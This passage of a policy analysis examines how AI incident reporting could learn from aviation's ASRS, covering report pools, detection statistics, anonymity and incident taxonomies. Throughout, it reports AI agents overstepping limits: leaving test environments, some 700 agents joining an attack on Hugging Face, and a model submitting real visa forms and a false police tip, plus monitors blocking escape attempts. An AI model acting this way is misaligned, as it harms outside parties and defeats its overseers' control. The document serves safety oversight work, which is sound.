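SAFE offers no formal safe harbour. Its backers expect companies to take part because cybersecurity teams already share information about threats, and Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But that information usually concerns an outside attacker. A SAFE report would often describe harm the company's own agent had done to someone else, which the company's lawyers might be much less willing to share.

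### Who should hold the reports?

In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, mandatory reports usually go to regulators, which can order companies to fix problems. But companies fear punishment, and a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad. The FAA faced such a conflict near Reagan National.

A body like NASA is easier to trust, and in the United States NIST is usually proposed for this role. It is already one of the three agencies that accept voluntary reports under the October guidance. But under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, the hub's staff might pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, with unspecified steps to limit retribution. NASA passes on only reports of crimes and accidents. Developers would need a similarly clear rule to decide whether to report.

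Funding could also be a problem. The US AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST responsible for AI safety, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, and the proposed hub would have cost at least that much.

Having a neutral body hold the reports does not guarantee that companies will take part. NASA also runs the railways' Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which the Federal Railroad Administration modelled on ASRS. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and that some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Pilots can report to NASA without their airline's agreement, but the railway system depended on companies deciding to join. AI proposals that rely on companies to volunteer would face the same difficulty, and Wei and Heim think competition between developers could make it worse.

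Industry groups have been quicker to get the largest developers to take part. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The pilot for this sharing covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum says sharing has led to concrete improvements, but its brief does not describe them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how the agreement works unclear.

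The agreement is deliberately narrow. It covers an incident only if the incident reveals one of the three kinds of information, so an agent's mistake with an ordinary web form might not qualify. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. That is probably true, but without such a duty, outsiders could not tell whether six companies knew about a danger that no government had heard of.

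CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* makes a related criticism of SAFE from a pilot's point of view. Its author, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official, once flew into the edge of restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, and he mistook an instruction to stay out for clearance to enter. He reported the incident because NASA could not punish him and had no commercial interest in the outcome.

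Companies and other participating organisations would run SAFE, and governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers", so it would have no equivalent of NASA's role in ASRS. Accascina fears that the founding members will define what counts as an incident before anyone else has a say. He wants public bodies such as the OECD to help shape the categories, but without a veto or access to confidential reports. He also favours rules similar to those of ASRS, under which reports would stay confidential, their lessons would be public by default, and the company involved would not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

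A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that pilots report to ASRS because they get limited immunity, and that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies the same after the summer's disclosures. He added that radar operators can see an aircraft without a report, whereas the public knew nothing about the AI incidents until the companies chose to disclose them. When asked what SAFE could offer, Accascina said it would at least provide a common record. The lack of such a record is the main gap in the current arrangements.

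### Who would report?

A pilot who reports to ASRS usually saw what happened, understands it, may have been partly at fault and gains personally from reporting. In AI, the people who saw an incident, understand it, were partly at fault or would gain from reporting it are often different people.

A developer's employees are the closest equivalent to pilots as reporters, since they set up the tests and can read the transcripts. But an engineer has no licence for a regulator to suspend and is more likely to fear the employer, so a waiver of government penalties would help little. Croxton and colleagues instead propose legal protection against retaliation. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes depend on trade unions, which Wei and Heim describe as virtually non-existent in the AI industry.

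Businesses that deploy a model may see harm that its developer cannot, especially if they run an open model on their own computers. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole chain of companies between the developer and the user. These businesses may worry about how their own customers will react, and they may not know whether a failure came from the model or from how they set it up.

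Outside evaluators often understand a failure well but have nowhere to report it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) say that independent researchers lack legal protection and that many report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send a standard report to every company concerned. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents a reporting tool meant to address similar problems. It notes that even experienced researchers often do not know where to report, and that reporting a flaw to one developer does not make it faster to report it to another. A flaw is not yet an incident, but a flaw found in several companies' systems could lead to the same incident at each.

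Users and bystanders are the most numerous potential reporters and may be the first to notice harm. But they also know the least about its cause and could overwhelm a safety system with product complaints.

Aviation also relies on several kinds of reporter. In the full version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) count at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programmes for different groups of workers. They also cite a study estimating that 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources.

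To combine AI reports in this way, analysts would have to recognise when two reports describe the same event. If the Philadelphia police had reported a strange anonymous tip, and Anthropic had separately reported a model filling in a form, the time and web address might have been enough to connect the two reports. With thousands of reports about agents from several developers, analysts would need something more reliable, such as the better agent attribution that GovAI recommends.

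## Report numbers and anonymity with only a few developers

Even if every frontier developer joined a pool of incident reports, the pool would have few members and might receive few reports. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of what it could reveal, but depends on assumptions that AI incidents probably don't all meet.

### How much a count varies by chance

When events happen independently at a steady average rate, the number in any one period still varies by chance. If the average is N, a count typically differs from it by about the square root of N. This variation is 31.6% of the average when N is 10 and 10% when N is 100 (Dhillon 2012, *photon statistics*, astronomy course notes).

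NASA received 8,846 ASRS reports in February 2026. Chance variation in a count that size is about its square root, which is 94 reports, or about 1%. If the total moved by 10% the next month, chance would be a poor explanation, and analysts could look for a change in traffic or in people's willingness to report.

Suppose that five AI developers each file four reports a year. The pool then receives an average of five reports a quarter, and the count typically varies by about 45%. Even if nothing changes, it will fall between two and ten in about 95% of quarters. Chance alone could easily produce a rise from three reports in spring to eight in summer, which an official might mistake for a sign that agents had become much less safe.

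### How many reports it takes to detect a change

Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of events needed to compare two rates. McGill University's *Sample Size Requirements for Comparison of Rates* reproduces it from a 1991 handbook on field trials against tropical diseases. Rearranged to give the number of events expected in the first period, it is:

e = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (R + 1) / (R − 1)²

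R is the second period's rate divided by the first period's. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if nothing has changed, the analyst will wrongly announce a change 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the analyst will detect a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time. For a doubling, R is 2 and the formula gives 7.84 × 3 / 1, or about 24 events. For a 20% rise, R is 1.2 and it gives 7.84 × 2.2 / 0.04, or about 431.

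The table shows how long each of the two periods would have to last for the invented developers.

| Change in the rate | Events needed in the first period | Five developers together (20 reports a year) | One developer alone (4 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 8 | 5 months | 2 years |
| Doubles | 24 | 14 months | 6 years |
| Rises by 20% | 431 | 22 years | 108 years |
| Falls by 20% | 353 | 18 years | 88 years |
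| Halves | 47 | 2 years 4 months | 12 years |

Pooling lets analysts detect changes five times faster, which helps when the changes are large. They could see within a few years that a problem had doubled, but not whether a remedy had cut incidents by a fifth. Sorting the reports into categories also cancels the gain in speed, because a category with a fifth of the pool's reports would take as long to analyse as one developer's entire record.

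ASRS takes in 431 reports in about a day and a half, but those cover every kind of problem in American aviation. It holds only 33 public reports of close calls with helicopters near Reagan National over 37 years. Nobody could have measured a trend in those either, but they were still useful as descriptions of the hazard.

### What a year without incidents shows

The formula does not work when the count is zero, but an approximation called the *rule of three* does. If an event has not happened in n trials, its true rate could be as high as 3/n at the 95% confidence level, because when three events are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

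Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and no agent escapes. The true rate could still be as high as one escape in 3,333 tests. At that rate, another million tests under the same conditions would produce about 300 escapes, without any change in the developer's models.

The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed an escape. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, therefore tells researchers who find no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts missed an incident from January. If a company detects only half of its incidents, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. Drug-safety analysts sometimes allow for much worse under-reporting. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating a calculation with the observed cases multiplied by up to 10. Multiplying has no effect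 when a company has no known incidents, so the upper limit would have to be multiplied instead, which raises it to as much as 30/n.

The first official AI figures may well raise this problem. California's Office of Emergency Services must send its first yearly report on critical safety incidents to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The state defines these incidents so narrowly that the report could contain none. Even if developers found and reported every incident the law covers, a year with none would be compatible with a long-run average of three a year.

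### When one fault causes many incidents

All of these calculations assume that one incident does not make another more likely. This is roughly true of two crews who misread different charts at different airports. But AI agents often share a model, and Stein (2026) warns in *How are AI agents used?* that an alignment failure in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it. A single bad update could then cause failures in many places at once.

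The breach of Hugging Face shows how hard it is even to decide what to count. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An analyst who counted each attacking agent would record 700 events, with a chance variation of less than 4%. But the agents came from one company and took part in one attack, so statistically they are much closer to a single event.

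Anthropic's disclosures have the same problem on a smaller scale. The four cybersecurity cases, 20 visa applications and one police tip make 25 events. But the cybersecurity cases shared one cause and the visa applications shared another, so there may have been only three separate causes. A count of 25 independent events typically varies by 20%, compared with 58% for a count of three.

If each cause produces the same number of reports, the variation in the total depends on the number of causes. A total of 100 reports from 100 separate causes typically varies by 10. If four causes produce 25 reports each, the total typically varies by two causes, or 50 reports. The 24 events needed to detect a doubling should therefore have 24 separate causes, which a small pool might take many years to collect.

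Models may not last that long. An airliner type stays in service for decades, so analysts can compare this year's reports with those from ten years ago. If all five AI developers replaced their models every four months, the pool would receive about seven reports per generation, and analysts could reliably detect only a more than threefold change between generations. An analyst comparing one developer's new model with its old one would have one or two reports about each.

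Aviation has linked reports too, such as when many crews complain about the same chart, but no single fault is likely to account for half of ASRS's intake.

### What to divide the count by

The formula also assumes equal exposure in both periods. European aviation nearly has an agreed measure of exposure, because a flight is easy to define and air traffic services record it whether or not anything goes wrong. EASA counted more than 7.7 million flights in European traffic in 2024. Exposure for AI agents could be measured in several ways, each with a different flaw.

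| Measure | Advantage | Weakness | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Simple | A person with one question counts as much as a company with a thousand agents | The company that provides the service |
| Tasks | Closest to a flight | A task can take a minute or several days | The company that runs the agent |
| Agent-hours | Resembles flight hours | A faster agent does more in an hour | The company that runs the agent |
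| Tool calls | Close to the moment when harm can happen | Reading a file counts as much as making a payment | Whoever keeps the agent's logs |

The choice can greatly change a rate. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one per 47,000. In a later search, it confirmed four in 481 million, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts gave Claude much less opportunity to break into anything.

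The best public data on agents' activity come from Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Stein studied 177,436 publicly available tools that agents can use, for example to search a database, send an email or control a browser. Developers package these tools in programs called MCP servers, named after the standard that connects them to agents. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of tools rose 36-fold, and downloads of the servers rose 175-fold, from about 80,000 to 14 million.

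Suppose reported incidents rose tenfold over the same period. Incidents per published tool would have fallen by 72%, and incidents per download by 94%. If the number of users had grown only fivefold, incidents per user would have doubled. A company that wanted to look safe could choose the most favorable of these measures.

Agents are also doing different things. Tools that act on the outside world, rather than just reading or analysing information, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (*How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the same research, gives 24% as the starting figure.) The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. An hour of agent activity therefore probably carries more risk in 2026 than it did in 2024, which a simple total of hours would not show.

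Downloads are also only a rough measure of use. They count installations, so an agent that calls a tool once can add as much to the count as one that calls it a million times. They leave out private copies and many tools that run on remote servers, and Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. Researchers also can't tell from downloads how agents use general-purpose tools, such as whether an agent used a browser tool to read the news or to file a visa application.

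The companies that run agents have much better data. For *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Perplexity, drew on hundreds of millions of user interactions with the company's agent. Outsiders can rarely use such data. According to the *2025 AI Agent Index*, researchers and policymakers have little visibility into important aspects of how companies deploy agents.

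A pool could ask its members to submit incident reports and monthly usage totals, such as agent-hours and tool calls, with reading and acting counted separately. Companies might object that these figures reveal how well their products are selling. Publishing only the combined total would help, although each member could still subtract its own figure to learn its rivals' combined total.

### Why removing the name may not hide the company

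If the pool of five developers circulates an incident report without the company's name, readers who know roughly how each developer works may also be able to identify the company by ruling out the others.

| Detail in the record | Developers it could describe |
|---|---|
| An agent left its test environment | 5 |
| An outside partner had built the test | 3 |
| The agent was controlling a web browser | 2 |
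| It happened in the week before a new model's release | 1 |

Three ordinary details are enough to identify a developer, and a rival may need fewer because it can rule itself out. A New York report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California's reports must include the incident's nature and date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A report in either state could identify the developer even with the developer's name removed.

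A yes-or-no fact can halve the number of possible sources, so two or three such facts can identify one of five developers. Identifying one of roughly 100,000 American airline pilots would take about 17, which is why NASA can publish a detailed account without revealing who the pilot is. Airlines are harder to anonymize than pilots, since five or six facts could be enough to identify one of the 45 that take part in ASIAS.

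The pool's staff could remove more details, but those details often make a report useful. The name of an outside test partner, for example, could link several developers' incidents, but it would also help rivals work out who had reported.

Another option is to publish a hazard only after several companies have reported it. Suppose each of the five has a 30% chance of reporting a certain hazard in a given year, independently of the others. At least one will report it in 83% of years, but at least three will in only 16%, so requiring three companies would suppress most of the warnings. Requiring two would raise the figure to 47%, but each of the two would then know that one of its four rivals had the same problem.

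A small pool can more realistically promise confidentiality than anonymity. Its analysts would know which company had reported and, unlike NASA's, could go back to it with questions at any time. They could warn members about a hazard at once and delay the full account until readers could no longer use a release date or a news story to identify the company. Editing the reports would not be enough to protect developers, so they would have to trust the analysts and the legal limits on using the reports.

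### Ways to enlarge the pool

Near misses should be more common than incidents that do harm. The usual estimate comes from Heinrich, who proposed more than 60 years ago that workplaces have 300 near misses for every 29 minor injuries and one major injury. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a guideline for Indian intensive care units, notes that people call this ratio a law although it was only an estimate. If the ratio held for AI, a pool with one serious incident a year would also receive 300 near-miss reports, enough to detect a rise of about 24% from one year to the next.

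There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for AI, and a count of near misses can mislead. Suppose a developer's agents try to escape their test environments 100 times a year, and the developer improves its monitor so that it blocks 90 attempts instead of 50. Near misses rise by 80%, but escapes fall by 80%. A rising count could therefore mean that monitoring has improved, though the reports would still show what the agents were trying to do.

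If 2,000 businesses that use AI agents each filed a report every other year, the pool would receive about 1,000 reports a year, and that total would vary by about 3% by chance. The businesses would also be much harder to identify than the developers.

These reports would give the developer less anonymity, because analysts need to know which model was involved. They also might not have separate causes. If 600 businesses complained after one faulty update, analysts would learn a great deal about that update but little about anything else.

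Software could automatically count certain events in developers' logs, much as radar counted the close passes near Reagan National. These counts would not depend on people's willingness to report, and the same logs can supply the exposure figures. Developers would first have to agree on what to count, which the FAA had not settled for close encounters between aircraft. Reviewing the results is also a large job, as Anthropic's search showed. Users may not want an outside body to search their conversations, so each developer would probably have to run the search itself and submit auditable totals.

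Stein suggests also measuring agents' actions in outside systems, such as code-sharing sites and payment networks. That would reduce dependence on developers, but the operators of those systems would need a way to tell agents from people, which the State Department apparently lacked.

Investigating each case in depth does not require a large sample. The NTSB identified the misunderstanding behind the crash of Flight 514 from that one accident, and the voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face breach also produced concrete lessons. An investigation can show whether 700 agents acted for one reason or several, which a count cannot.

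Investigation costs more per case, however, and cannot establish how common a problem is. Investigators need full logs and access to the company's staff, so the company cannot stay anonymous to them. They also need to learn of the incident first. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, by the companies their agents had breached, and by government evaluators.

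With so few developers, one well-described case may be more useful than several years of counts, because every other developer can search its own records for similar incidents. This happened to some extent in 2026. Matias and Zhang report that after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

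## Shared categories and severity scales for AI incidents

A developer's staff must decide what makes two incidents alike before they can search their records for incidents like another company's. In aviation, the ADREP codes define much of this in advance. Several groups have written categories for AI incidents and tested them on real cases, and some have measured how often different people put the same case in the same category.

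### A database built from press reports

The AI Incident Database, the best-known collection of AI incidents, was modeled on the NTSB's aviation accident database and on a public list that gives each known software flaw a number (McGregor, 2020, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*). Anyone can submit a link to a published report. Editors review it and file it with other reports of the same event under one incident number. Incident 3, for example, covers the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and had 18 reports in 2020.

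By late September 2026, the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,697 and report number 7,977. These are serial numbers, so the actual totals may differ slightly.

An airline has to report a near miss even if nobody outside the company hears of it. The AI Incident Database only includes incidents that someone has already described publicly, so it cannot include an AI model's escape attempt that the developer's monitor blocked and the developer never disclosed. Editors can also add an incident years after it was first published. In September 2026 they added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, which a local television station had covered in October 2022. Counting incidents by date of entry would make this case look new.

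The entries also depend on very few people. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database by May 2024. If one of them lost interest or took up a new subject, the figures could change noticeably.

The most important difference from aviation is that nobody investigates most of the incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the database for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). They concluded that the database falls short of its original purpose because press reports rarely contain enough technical detail to help another developer avoid the same mistake. Since 2023, the editors have tried to make up for this by recording official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

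Richards and colleagues point to an exception. Transport regulators investigated the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian and published their findings, which allowed another researcher to identify 24 sources of risk, from technical faults to the company's culture.

### Three collections and their definitions

Two other large public collections also rely on news reports. AIAAIC is a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The OECD runs an AI Incidents Monitor that follows the world's news media in near real time.

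The OECD, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC define an incident differently. The OECD requires actual harm or a breach of human rights. The AI Incident Database also accepts an alleged "near harm". AIAAIC counts a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis only if it "becomes public". AIAAIC has listed complaints that Adobe trained an image generator on competitors' pictures. Agarwal and Nene say that whether this is an incident depends on the definition.

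These choices, along with different ways of collecting news, produce very different totals. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) took 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor. A journalist using the OECD's collection could report nearly six times as many AI incidents as one using the AI Incident Database.

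Combining the collections is difficult too. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC shared only six fields: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. AIAAIC had 12 more, including country, industry and technology, while the AI Incident Database had a field for who was harmed. An analyst could not compare the two collections by country or industry without rereading the cases. Neither contained enough information to judge reliably how severe an incident was.

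According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the OECD has proposed a common reporting framework to make incidents easier to compare. The OECD's monitor already has fields for the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model, its task and any remedy. These fields are broad enough to cover a medical chatbot or a self-driving car, but two people may still fill in the same form differently.

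### One incident in two category systems

Jiao and colleagues labeled each of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children with one category of harm to the individual, one category of harm to society, and one main failure. One case was the death by suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months.

NIST presented a simpler system at its May 2026 workshop. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separates attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause, and divides the second group into misuse and malfunction. The right-hand column below shows how an official would probably apply these categories to the same case.

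| | Jiao and colleagues' coding | Probable coding under NIST's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Loss of life; damage to public health | Harm caused by AI |
| What went wrong | Overreliance or misleading humanlike design | Malfunction, if the chatbot encouraged self-harm |
| Evidence needed | How the product worked and how the relationship developed | What the chatbot wrote |

The two systems differ on whether the chatbot malfunctioned. Jiao and colleagues point out that months of conversation can end in harm without any single message being dangerous, so the product may have behaved as its designers intended. NIST's list of malfunctions includes encouraging a user's delusions or self-harm, so the classification depends on what the chatbot wrote. An analyst counting malfunctions might therefore include this death under one system but not the other. The remedies also differ, because better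 filtering of individual messages would not fix a design that encourages dependence.

Anthropic's visa application case fits neither group in NIST's May categories, because nobody had attacked the model and leaving 20 forms unprocessed did little or no harm. It probably meets the definition of a control incident that NIST and two other agencies issued five months later. Editors of the AI Incident Database could also accept it as a near harm under the database's rules.

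The editors would then have to decide whether to record one incident or 20. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed the term *variant* for an event that has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. The editors could record the visa applications as one incident with 19 variants, and they would not have to record the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents as 700 incidents. This would remove much of the distortion that linked events cause in a small pool. But the editors can identify variants only if they know the cause, which press reports often omit.

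### How often people agree

Two people can agree often by luck, especially when most incidents belong in the same category. Researchers therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each mark 10% of incidents as potentially catastrophic. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 82% of incidents, mostly because both would leave them unmarked. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or only 0.56. For Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, a value above 0.80 by convention supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

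Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on a random sample of their incidents before the coders discussed their differences. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) reports a similar test of categories for application type and ethical problem, using cases from the AI Incident Database. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a study of AI security incidents, three people tagged the same cases, and the researchers calculated how much their tags overlapped. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers a much narrower subject, failures in the services that run AI models for users. *Towards Safer Operations* (2023) uses reports of high-pressure gas incidents, which offer a comparison from outside AI.

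| Study | What people coded | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | 150 incidents | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Main failure | 150 incidents | Alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether a worst case was plausible | 150 incidents | Kappa 0.58 |
| *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* | Applications and ethical problems | Cases from the AI Incident Database | Alpha 0.94 on average |
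| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Security tags | 5 incidents | Overlap 0.71 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Four root causes | 31 incidents | Kappa 0.89 |
| *Towards Safer Operations* | Gas incident reports | 100 reports | Kappa 0.54 |

The scores are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different measures and some samples were tiny. But within Jiao and colleagues' study, coders agreed more on who was harmed and how than on what had failed. They had particular trouble telling improper use from malicious use. News stories usually describe the harm, but readers may have to guess the cause.

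A high average can also hide poor agreement in one category. The ethics study averaged 0.94 but scored only 0.43 for AI in recruitment. One coder had put dismissals decided by AI under recruitment, and the other had put them under supervision of workers. One more line in the coding rules would have settled where they belonged, but the test was needed to reveal that the line was missing.

Such disagreements matter most in a small pool. Suppose a category has 12 clear cases and 12 borderline ones each year. A strict coder would count 12 and a generous one 24. If the generous coder replaced the strict one, the count would double, and an official could mistake the change of staff for a serious decline in safety.

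The result from the AI services is the most encouraging for frontier developers. Two people first coded about a fifth of the 156 incidents and rewrote the rules wherever they disagreed. Five engineers then divided the incidents among themselves, and a second round of coding on 31 of them matched the first about 90% of the time. With so few cases, the true kappa could plausibly be as low as 0.75. The engineers also chose from only four causes, such as an infrastructure failure or a badly configured model, which is easier than deciding whether an agent broke an implicit limit.

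### Sorting and matching by software

Language models can already do some of this work. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, the overlap between ChatGPT's tags and those of human coders was about 0.55, compared with 0.71 among the humans. That was in 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Popchanovska and colleagues used a newer model to extract what companies and governments had done after each incident. A different model checked a sample of 375 extracted statements against the original articles and rated 86.7% of the statements faithful.

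Most of the errors were dropped hedges or attributions. If an article quotes a company as saying it fixed a fault and the record omits the attribution, the database presents the company's claim as fact. A pool used to check whether developers have carried out their remedies would be unreliable if it contained many such errors.

Software is better at recognising that two articles describe the same event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the AI Incident Database, where editors normally match reports to incidents by hand. The paper's program compares the meaning of a new report with the descriptions of 815 known incidents and ranks the most similar. It placed the right incident in the top three 98.2% of the time. The figure fell to 77.2% with titles alone, and a traditional method based on shared words reached 58.4%.

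The test used only reports that editors had already linked to an incident, so the program never had to recognise a new one. News articles about the same event also tend to repeat the same names and places. With a pool of developers' reports, the program would more often have to connect different events with the same cause, such as two agents that left different tests because a page failed to load. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that a program that relies on similar wording may miss causes that the text does not state. Such a program could still have helped connect Anthropic's report of the false tip with a report from the Philadelphia police.

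### What a record of an agent incident should contain

Better categories will help only if the record includes the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a framework from GovAI, divides possible causes into three kinds. *System* factors include what the model learned in training. *Contextual* factors are features of the situation, such as a malicious instruction on a web page. *Cognitive* factors are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

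All three could have contributed to the visa applications. Training might have made the model too persistent, the practice form failed to load, and the model may have taken the real form for an acceptable substitute. The framework lists three kinds of evidence that would help investigators tell these explanations apart.

| Evidence | Examples for the visa applications | What investigators could learn |
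|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, browser history and the model's written reasoning | Whether the model realised that the second form was real |
| System documentation and access | Model version, training details and a way to run the model again | Whether the fault lies in this version or also in others |
| Information about tools | What the browser could reach and submit | Whether anything should have blocked the State Department's website |

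An AI agent's activity log resembles an aircraft's recorders because it can contain both the agent's actions and its written reasoning. After the crash of Flight 514, investigators knew the path the aircraft had flown and what the captain had said about the minimum altitude. Neither kind of record fully explains why something happened, because a crew does not say everything it thinks and a model's written reasoning may omit what led to its action.

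After an AI incident, investigators can give the same model the same task again. This is an advantage over aviation, where they cannot put the same crew back in the same situation. Agents do not always respond the same way, so investigators would need to repeat the task many times. If the model submitted the real form in 30 of 100 runs, they would know that the first case was not a freak event, and could test whether a new instruction reduced the number.

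The developer normally holds both the logs and the model, and the logs may contain users' private messages and browsing history. GovAI's framework therefore separates what a company should put in its report from what it should keep and give investigators on request. A pool's operators could collect a short coded record of each incident and request the full log only in serious cases, provided the company keeps the log long enough. NIST's report on its May workshop lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for the agency's future work.

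### Severity scales

The October key practices leave severity scores to future work, though NIST, NSA and CISA say that the agent's actions and their impact on internal or external systems affect severity.

Until developers have a common scale, they will have to use their own, and their scores will be hard to combine. One company might score the visa applications by what happened and give them 1 out of 5, since the department processed none of them. Another might score what could have happened if the form had taken effect at once, and give them 4. Averaging the scores to 2.5 would be meaningless because they measure different things. European aviation authorities had the same problem before they adopted a common risk score.

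The part of the European score that counts remaining safety barriers could be adapted to AI fairly easily. The key practices already describe many of the barriers: clear instructions, access to only the necessary tools, a list of permitted websites, a monitored internet connection, and a way to stop the agent quickly. A coder could record which of these failed, which were missing, and which one stopped the agent. In the case of the false police tip, the last barrier was a spam filter that the developer did not control, so the incident should score worse than if the developer's own monitor had blocked the form.

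Estimating the possible harm would be much harder. European officials base their estimate mainly on the size of the aircraft, but an agent with a web browser has no comparable measure. The same fault could make it submit a useless form or send an irreversible payment. Jiao and colleagues' coders agreed least, with a score of 0.58, on whether a worst case was plausible. A workable scale might therefore score the actual harm and the remaining barriers separately, and describe the worst case in writing instead of scoring it.

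### Can AI have anything like aviation's taxonomy?

McGregor identified the main objection in 2020, which is that aviation accidents share "a well-defined operational context", whereas people can use AI for almost anything. Every airliner taxis, takes off, cruises and lands, so *phase of flight* is a meaningful field for every report. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's home page listed one incident in which a medical note-taking program invented a patient's drug use and another in which a knife attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. It is hard to think of a similar field that would help analysts compare the two. McGregor responded to this problem by letting outside groups add their own taxonomies to the database instead of imposing one.

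Aviation also has better-informed coders. NASA's analysts have years of experience in the industry and can telephone the reporter. People coding AI incidents from the news often have to infer the cause. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) has coders do this by drawing on similar past incidents and expert knowledge. The resulting guesses may be sensible, but pooling them would produce data that partly reflects what experts already believed about why AI fails.

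The categories may also go out of date or prove incomplete. Popchanovska and colleagues drew a taxonomy of safety measures from 13 published frameworks, but had to add four categories, including legal action and denial, when they applied it to real incidents. More than three quarters of the entries they classified contained at least one of the added types of response. News coverage inflates that share because engineering fixes, unlike lawsuits, are usually not public. Still, the result shows how easily experts can overlook common events when they write categories in advance.

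These objections are strong against a single taxonomy for all of AI but weaker against one for frontier developers, whose agents have much more in common. Each agent has a model, instructions, tools, permissions and an environment. The developers also have the logs, so the people classifying incidents would not have to work from news stories. Aviation's own incident classification is far from perfect, since more than half of recent European records lacked a risk score.

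A narrow taxonomy could begin with four short lists: the stage of development or use, the limit the agent crossed, what it affected, and what stopped it. The breach of Hugging Face would be easy to code, as an agent that left a test and entered another organisation's systems. The visa applications would also be easy to code, as an agent that left a practice site and used a live one. The police tip would be harder because it is unclear which limit, if any, the model crossed.

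New kinds of failure would still appear, and changing the category lists to include them would normally make new data hard to compare with data from earlier years. But if developers kept their logs, software could recode the old incidents each time the lists changed, and people could check a sample of the results. Aviation authorities would struggle to do this with decades of brief written reports.

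Developers could test such a taxonomy before anyone required them to use it. Staff at each company could independently code the same 30 incident descriptions, including awkward cases like the police tip, then compare answers and rewrite the categories that caused the most disagreement. The engineers who coded AI service failures began in much the same way, with about as many incidents.
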